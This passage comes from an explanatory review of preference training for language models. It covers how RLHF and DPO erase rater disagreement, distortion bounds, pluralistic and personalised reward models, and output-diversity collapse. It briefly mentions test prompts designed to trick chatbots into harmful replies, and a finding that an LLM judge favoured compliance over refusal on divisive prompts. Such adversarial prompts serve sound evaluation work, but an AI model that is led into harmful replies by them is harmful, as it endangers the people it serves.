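More than three quarters of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an unclear request. The researchers labeled the disagreements based on their own interpretations, and agreed only moderately with each other (0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Still, errors in the answers explain a minority of the cases, and even then, two people may both see an error but disagree about how much it matters.

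Developers often discard information about disagreement. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, and many other datasets keep only the majority choice when several people vote.

### How a 60/40 split becomes near unanimity

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's choices gives A a lead of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 points. In the solution that RLHF and DPO share, training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by exp(lead/β). If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, that factor is exp(4.05), or about 58, so the trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

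With β at 0.5, the model would give A 69% of the time, and with β at 1 it would reproduce the 60/40 split. But developers don't choose β to match how opinion is divided.

A lead of 0.405 also fits two different populations. Everyone might be nearly indifferent and choose A 60% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Hardly anybody then loses much if the language model always gives A. Or 60% of people might always want A and 40% always want B, in which case a language model that always gives A gives two people in five the answer they didn't want.

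Even with two camps, it isn't obvious that the model should copy the split. If it can't tell who is asking, always giving A satisfies the 60% of people who prefer it. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average. A model that knew which camp each person belonged to could satisfy everybody.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

With more than two answers, pooled training doesn't always favour the majority's choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons,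 pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Suppose 60% of parents rank three explanations of the sky in the order A, B, C. The other 40% want more science and rank them B, C, A.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (milk and torch) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (technical) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

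Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices puts B 0.31 points ahead of A, although 60% of parents prefer A to B. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the trained model gives B about 95% of the time. It almost never gives C, yet including C reversed the result. With only A and B in the dataset, the same parents' choices would have produced a model that gives A 98% of the time.

The name "Borda count" comes from an election rule, which Zhao and colleagues describe in its usual form. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. For every 100 parents, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins, and is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last. But voters can gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who rank A first pretended to prefer C to B, B would drop to 80 points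 and A would win.

Comparisons can favor the majority's choice even when a minority has much more at stake. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of users gain 10 points from this information and the other 80% lose 1 point. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning the grants. This is the same problem as in the example of the three puzzles.

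Training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their average value if individual differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover that ranking for every population from pooled comparisons alone.

Average value is a debatable goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies it with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Roughly, society must maximise the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both choose consistently between gambles, society treats everyone symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are. Siththaranjan and colleagues are more cautious because, although an average would help the low-income students, it would also give more weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

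### How much average value a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, accept average utility as the goal and ask how far short of it each training method can fall. They define a method's distortion as the worst case, over all populations, of

(highest average utility that any permitted model could reach) / (average utility of the trained model)

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people may get half the value they could have had. The permitted models are those within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model.

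The results assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1, and chooses an answer worth u₁ over one worth u₂ with probability σ(k(u₁ − u₂)). The number k is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With k = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, and the bounds below apply when the number of comparisons is unlimited.

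If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

once there are many possible answers. For k = 5 this is about 2.5. To see why, suppose that 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The few enthusiasts nearly always choose the special answer, and everyone else chooses against it only slightly more often than not. The two effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits about 50/50. The special answer is worth 0.025 on average and each of the others about 0.01, but the comparisons look like coin flips and no algorithm can tell which answer is special.

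For large k, the bounds are approximately as follows.

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee from one comparison per person | k/2 | k/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | k/2 | k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between k and k²/4 | Can grow exponentially with k |

Nash learning looks for the mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats in more than half of comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score. This mixture must at least tie with the one that has the highest average utility, which limits how far its own average utility can fall below that. For the parents above, with no limit on distance, Nash learning would always give A, because A beats both B and C. It would also always give A in the simple 60/40 case. So the guarantee on average utility does not preserve a minority's answer.

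RLHF's exponential bound depends on a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference model. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular answer, C, that the reference model almost never produces. The scores of two other answers, A and B, then depend mainly on how they do against C. If a tiny minority loves B and the majority only mildly likes A, B can win slightly more comparisons with C and get the higher score. The limit on distance from the reference model keeps the trained model from moving to C, so it moves to B, even though people value A far more on average.

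A developer could create such a mismatch by training on a public collection of other models' answers. When the answers come from the reference model, Gölz and colleagues know of no exponential loss, but they haven't ruled one out. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues return to the mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which analyses RLHF with clipped rewards. Its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The exponential bound is probably more useful as a warning about badly matched data than as a prediction for ordinary training runs.

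### Guarantees for each group

A result can be good on average for a population but bad for some of its members. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the analysis to groups of users that may overlap. If half of all users value only A and half value only B, any fixed mixture gives an average of 0.5 points. A model with access to each user's group can give everyone 1 point.

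If groups don't overlap, a developer could train on each one separately. Overlap makes this harder because someone who is both a parent and a physicist still receives only one answer. Training separately on every combination of ten groups could mean 1,024 training problems, some with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm learns one policy that takes a user's group memberships as input. The policy matches the k/2-type bound for every group at once. The number of comparisons the algorithm needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group's share of the population shrinks. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the distance limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

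In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, the algorithm's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Roughly speaking, that group got 93% of the value available from its best fixed mixture instead of 78%. Four coffees are a much easier case than open-ended text. The method also requires someone to define the groups in advance, and the model has to know which groups a user belongs to whenever it answers. If group membership is unrelated to what people like, knowing it doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

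### Keeping disagreement in the reward

Other methods change what the reward model learns. A standard dataset with one anonymous choice per pair is enough for only some of them.

| What training produces | Judgements needed | Information about raters |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | One per pair | None |
| A distribution of scores per answer | One per pair, but several work better | None |
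| A set of reward models that matches the split | Several per pair | None |
| A separate score for each person | Several per person | Identity |

To get a distribution of scores, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. When a rater prefers y₁ to y₂, the loss is

−log Φ([μ(y₁) − μ(y₂)] / √(s(y₁)² + s(y₂)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as σ in the Bradley–Terry model. An answer that wins about half its comparisons against good and bad answers alike will get a large s, because no single score would fit that record.

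They tried this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The model's scores could reveal that the raters had applied different standards, although its input didn't include that information.

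Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the low end of each distribution as the score, so that an answer would need broad support to score well. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. The cautious version was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66% rather than 68%. The rule suits safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject an answer. On matters of taste, it would penalise an answer that 40% of people love and 60% dislike.

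Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models could not recognise pairs on which people had really disagreed. Even when trained on every annotator's choice, the models scored one answer above the other by about as much on these divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Using the size of the score gap to detect divisive pairs gave an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Models trained with the loss above reached 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but they predicted people's choices much less accurately than an ordinary reward model. Zhang and colleagues' own version, which also uses ties and whether a preference was slight or strong, reached 0.62 and 0.58 with no loss of accuracy. A model that predicted the spread of annotators' ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models still miss a lot of disagreement.

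The same problem affects evaluation. A language model used as a judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's divisive pairs, compared with 73% of the pairs on which people agreed. Zhang and colleagues also looked at the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses such a judge. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred compliance every time. A model designed to refuse whenever some users would find an answer unsafe will therefore score lower on the benchmark.

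### Several reward models in place of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of reward models, each with a weight. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the 60/40 split, one reward model with weight 0.6 could score A higher and another with weight 0.4 could score B higher. A developer could then train a separate language model with each reward model and show users answers from all of them, let users pick the model they like, or choose one at random for each request, using the weights as probabilities.

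The method first fits one reward model to the vote shares. It then trains another on the remaining errors, recalculates all the weights, and repeats. It needs several judgements of each pair but no record of who made them, which Halpern and colleagues consider an advantage. People who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and the same person may side with different people on different topics.

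On four datasets, three with human raters, sets of two to four reward models matched the vote shares on new prompts more closely than any single reward model that always picks a winner could. For a 60/40 pair, a model that always picks a winner predicts 100% for A, a squared error of 0.16. This standard isn't very demanding, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% exactly. The problem with a Bradley–Terry model arises later, when training turns that 60% into 98%. The reward models in each set did rank sampled answers differently, but Halpern and colleagues didn't train a language model on each of them, so the effect on the answers users would receive is still untested.

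Vote shares on pairs also leave much about people's full rankings undetermined. If every pair among A, B and C splits 50/50, half of the people might rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, in which case B is nobody's favourite. Or all six possible rankings might be equally common, in which case B is the favourite of a third of the people. A calibrated set could represent either population. Asking people to choose the best of the three would distinguish them.

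### Learning what one person wants

Personalisation accounts for disagreement most fully, because it gives each user a separate reward, but it also needs the most information about individuals. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reduces the information needed from each user by sharing almost all of the reward model's parameters between users. The shared part describes an answer by a list of features, and each user has only a small set of weights for them. If two of the features were brevity and hands-on activity, a child who wants to get back to her game would put most weight on brevity, and one who likes experiments would put it on activity. A few comparisons from a new user can then be enough to estimate the weights, if the features already capture what matters to that person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar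 description of people's preferences and tries to infer a new person's reward from a few example choices.

The evidence so far is mixed. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a preliminary study, found that separate reward models for groups of workers predicted those groups' choices better, but it didn't test what a language model would write after training on them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has only one query per user, so it is a poor test of methods that learn from several. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models built on small language models reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers, and much larger models acting as judges, such as GPT-5.4, did no better. Trained annotators also agreed only moderately in that study, and the paper suggests that the judge should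 ideally be the person the answer was written for.

Serving everyone their own preferences has drawbacks even when it works. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets small partly because they worry about echo chambers. They also note that disagreement matters less for some questions, such as basic safety, where a developer may reasonably want one standard for everybody.

### What demonstrations record about disagreement

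A single demonstration doesn't show whether people disagree. But if 100 people each answer the question about the sky, and 60 write A while 40 write B, SFT on all their answers teaches the model to give A 60% of the time and B 40%. Pooled preference training on a 60/40 split gave A 98% of the time with β = 0.1. Many demonstrations can therefore work better than comparisons for reproducing the proportions of different answers.

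But these 100 answers don't show which answers each person would accept. The 40 people who wrote B might be just as happy with A and have thought of the milk first, or they might consider A useless for a child. They would have written B in both cases. Asking them to choose between A and B wouldn't show which is true, because someone who picks B may still find A acceptable. A developer would have to show them A and ask whether it is acceptable.

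## Limited candidates and narrower outputs after preference training

Language models write most of the answers that raters compare, so the comparisons mostly rank the kinds of answer those models tend to give. A rater who sees two versions of the same plain explanation of why the sky is blue can choose the better one, but her choice doesn't show whether she would have preferred an explanation that used milk and a torch.

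SFT can shrink this range before rating begins. Suppose that after SFT the model gives A with probability 0.90, B with 0.03, C with 0.02 and D with 0.05. If the model writes two answers for a rater, both will be A 81% of the time. C and D will be paired 0.2% of the time, down from 16% before SFT. Even if the model writes four answers, only 11% of the sets will include B.

### What people prefer and what models offer

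*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model rarely writes the religious reply, raters can't choose it, and no training method can learn from their choices that some of them wanted it.

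To see how common such gaps are, the team, most of them at Meta, wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. Most concerned two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Each prompt came with the default answer from a Llama model and three prepared answers, one for each end of a scale and one balanced.

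The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, totalling 15,000 people, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked a favourite answer to 20 of the prompts, and the average of these choices gave a position between 0 and 1 on each scale. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales.

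In every country, people's positions centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner. Zhang, Milli and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41% of the human scores were at least that high on both. This figure describes people's average leanings, so it doesn't mean that people would dislike 59% of the models' answers. The main analysis also leaves out all cases where someone picked the Llama answer, which may make people look further from the models than they are.

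The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. They can evidently write such answers but rarely do in English unless asked.

### Training on candidates that hardly differ

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether models could learn these preferences from ordinary comparison data. They used prompts from PRISM, a public dataset with 1,500 raters and answers from 21 models, which they consider the most diverse of its kind. A GPT-4o judge simulated a rater who always prefers one set of values, such as traditional ones. They tried to teach this preference to two Llama models in four ways: ten examples in the prompt, SFT on the chosen answers, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

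All four failed on the ordinary candidates. After fine-tuning, the models beat their original versions on the chosen values only about half the time, as they would by chance. Drawing the candidates from 21 models instead of one didn't solve the problem.

Disagreement between raters can't explain this failure, because a single judge made all the choices. The judge made mistakes, matching hand-written labels 86% of the time on one scale and 78% on the other, but the same judge succeeded when the candidates were better. When both answers to a prompt are secular, a rater who wants a religious one has to choose between them for some other reason, and the model learns that other preference instead.

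The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set of candidates makes similar answers less likely to be included. A simple way to do this is to ask one model to write four answers together that reflect "diverse values", without naming any. On the 60 prompts, the share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, averaged across models. For survival values, it rose from 30% to 53%.

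Independent sampling would need far more answers to achieve this. If four samples include at least one traditional answer 15% of the time, each sample has about a 4% chance of being traditional, and it would take 23 samples to have a 60% chance of including one. This assumes all prompts are alike. If some almost never draw a traditional answer, even more samples would be needed. Raising the temperature makes word choices more random, but it did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

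With the new candidates, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions about 70 to 90% of the time. One Llama model prompted this way also produced much better training data than 21 models sampled independently.

The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, which helps with learning individual tastes. Annotators explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

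The new prompt improved the candidates, but 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer. Asking for diverse values also may not produce other kinds of diversity. For example, four explanations of the sky could differ in their attitude to science and religion without any of them mentioning a glass of milk.

### Why a rare answer stays rare

Suppose that raters do see B and like it exactly as much as A. Preference training still won't make B common if SFT has made it rare. Using the RLHF solution and the scores from the earlier example:

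| Answer | Score | After SFT | After preference training, β = 1 | After preference training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the demonstration) | 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| B (equally good) | 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C (too technical) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| D (false) | −1 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training has removed the bad answers, but almost all of their probability has gone to A. When training started from the model before SFT, the same scores led to a probability of 0.61 for B.

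GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the rule behind this. For any two answers, the solution satisfies

log[π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x)] = log[π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / β

If the scores are equal, the last term is zero and the ratio of the answers' probabilities doesn't change. A was 30 times as likely as B after SFT, so it stays 30 times as likely for every value of β, however weak the penalty for leaving the reference model.

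B could become as likely as A only if raters preferred it by β × log 30, or about 3.4β. With β = 1, that is 3.4 points, more than the gap between the clear explanation and the false one. With β = 0.1, it is only 0.34 points, but a lead of 0.68 would make B 30 times as likely as A. The model would regularly give both answers only if B's lead fell within a small range.

A weak penalty also magnifies small scoring errors. A reward model will rarely give two equally good answers exactly the same score. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that when β is 0.001, a value they describe as common, scoring 0.1 higher makes an answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training.

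In practice, training can make a model's outputs less varied even when the rewards are exactly equal. In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which had been more likely from the start. The formula describes the best solution to the objective, but training relies on sampled answers, so an answer that the model stops producing can no longer be rewarded.

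DPO has the same ideal solution, and any probability that it shifts to answers outside its dataset need not go to B.

### Output diversity after each stage

Concern that preference training reduces diversity goes back at least to Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues' *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on output diversity, RLHF helped models summarise unfamiliar kinds of text but made their outputs less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a later study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After this training, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, all the sampled answers had the same meaning.

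The Allen Institute released a copy of Olmo 3 from every stage of training, so researchers can compare the diversity of its answers between stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared three versions on 15 tasks. Think reasons at length before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers converted the answers, without the reasoning, into numerical representations of their meaning and measured the average distance between them. The table gives the changes as percentages of the pretrained model's diversity.

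| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed more diversity than DPO in both Think and Instruct, but how much DPO removed depended on how much SFT had left. Think's SFT data came from only two models, and DPO then had little diversity left to remove. Instruct's SFT started from Think's narrowed model but used data from a wider range of sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. More varied demonstrations can therefore restore some diversity. The later stages restored very little in Think and removed more in Instruct.

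Karouzos and colleagues compared finished models that differ in several ways, so they can show only that the losses were correlated with the data, not that the data caused them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also notes that the stage with the largest drop varies between model families, and that some models are more varied than the data they should match, so a lack of variety isn't inevitable.

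Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on an instruction-following test and 57 to 64% on mathematics, but only 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. In a 2025 study of open-ended programming by Shypula and colleagues, cited in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, preference-trained models wrote code that looked more alike but produced a wider range of valid programs than SFT or pretrained models, mainly because more of their programs worked.

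Whether stories become more or less diverse also depends on the measure. The variety of word sequences in Think's stories rose from 0.23 before fine-tuning to 0.80 at the end, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories were similar but worded differently, so a measure of overlapping phrases such as Self-BLEU could miss the similarity. A language model judge still preferred Think's stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

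A model with less varied outputs gains less from repeated sampling. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems in one attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for one model and by 7 points for the other, whose correct solutions were half as varied.

### How uniform finished chatbots are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 fully trained models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, so drawing candidates from several models may add less variety than expected.

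These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues give only the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, because they shared a topic and a format. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Human answers to the same requests would be the obvious standard, but neither team collected them.

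The metaphors were similarly concentrated, with some variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models compared time to a river. Other metaphors included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers, though many of these came from models that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one.

### Whether raters favour familiar text

Preference training could also reduce variety because of what raters like. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and predictable, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and base it on findings in psychology, for example that people like things more after repeated exposure and more readily believe statements that are easy to read. They write the score that raters' choices imply as

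r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is the answer's real quality, a pretrained model's log probability stands for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the RLHF solution gives

π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The exponent is greater than one whenever α is positive, so training exaggerates the model's existing preferences. With α and β both equal to one, the original blue sky model, before SFT, goes from making B three times as likely as A to making it nine times as likely, although the two are equally good. D, the familiar falsehood, ends at 6% instead of 4%. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because even a perfectly accurate reward model would reproduce the raters' bias.

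The main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness and checked whether the more probable answer had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. Moving the difference in probability from one standard deviation below its average to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

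However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more predictable than a muddled one, and raters who prefer it aren't biased. In a second test, pretrained models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52 to 62% of pairs from four datasets. This is weaker evidence, because the preferred answers may have been better and GPT-4 judged the answers in one dataset.

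The estimates of α also don't fit directly into the formula, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 for the per-token average is equivalent to 0.0057 for the whole answer. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7. Even an exponent of 1.06 can matter, because the probabilities of long answers often differ by many orders of magnitude.

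The formula also uses the same model to measure familiarity and to start preference training, which usually starts from an SFT model. If SFT has made A 30 times as likely as B, but raters find B more familiar because it was three times as likely in pretraining, the bias favours B. With α and β equal to one, A ends up only 10 times as likely as B.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that requires no training. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. The paper reports that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers. On a four-point scale, people rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a list and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found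 that asking for probabilities worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, simply asking for all the answers.

So the less common answers are still in the model, even if it rarely gives them in response to an ordinary request. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly reports that models that could describe a set of equally likely options still picked the same one in more than 94% of separate requests. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was switching off Think's reasoning, not asking for several answers at once.

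### Preference methods that reward variety

A developer who wants variety by default can change the training objective. The KL penalty combines a reward for spreading probability widely with a penalty for answers that are unlikely under the reference model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives these two parts separate weights. If β is the weight on staying close to the reference model and a is the weight on spreading out, the best model is

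π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x)^(β/a) × exp(r(x, y)/a)

With β = 1 and a = 2, the narrowed blue sky model ends at 75% for A, 14% for B, 7% for C and 4% for D. B is more than four times as common as under the ordinary objective, but D, the false answer, also rises from 0.3% to 4%. In the paper's experiments, the method produced more varied text, and it improved accuracy on hard problems when the model could make several attempts.

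*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising the average reward, which the KL penalty only restrains. The paper's method divides each reward by the answer's current probability, so that rare answers earn more and the model learns to give answers in proportion to their rewards. This suits tasks where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Scores from comparisons have no natural zero, and the choice of zero changes the resulting probabilities. In the blue sky example, adding 1 to every score would give D a probability of zero, while adding 10 would give it 20%.

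Comparisons can also reward variety directly. In their work on detecting false answers, Li, Dai and Li built DPO pairs from whole lists of answers, preferring lists that worded the same answer in several ways over repetitive ones. Models trained on these pairs detected wrong answers better than models trained with ordinary SFT in eight of nine cases. For Llama on trivia questions, AUROC was 0.816 with DPO and 0.775 with ordinary SFT. As with their SFT method, the answers varied only in wording. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead trains a model with special tokens that each call for a different kind of answer.

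GX-Chen and colleagues' own method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), corrects for the fixed ratio. It finds the good answer z that the reference model considers most likely and gives every other answer above a quality threshold the reward

r(x, z) + β log[π_ref(z | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

In the example, with β = 1 and a threshold of 2, z is A, and B's reward rises from 2 to 5.4. This increase exactly offsets A's higher starting probability, so A and B each end with a probability just under one half, while C and D stay below 1%.

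In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to give both about equally often. On creative requests, MARA scored 1.45 to 1.60 on a separate reward model, depending on the type of penalty, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It gave 4.1 to 4.6 clearly different answers per request, compared with 4.0 for GRPO. That difference could be partly chance, since each count has a standard error of about 0.25. The average distance in meaning between answers didn't improve.

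MARA can raise the reward only for answers the model produces during training. If the model writes 16 answers to the question about the sky and B has a probability of 0.03, there is a 61% chance that none of them is B.
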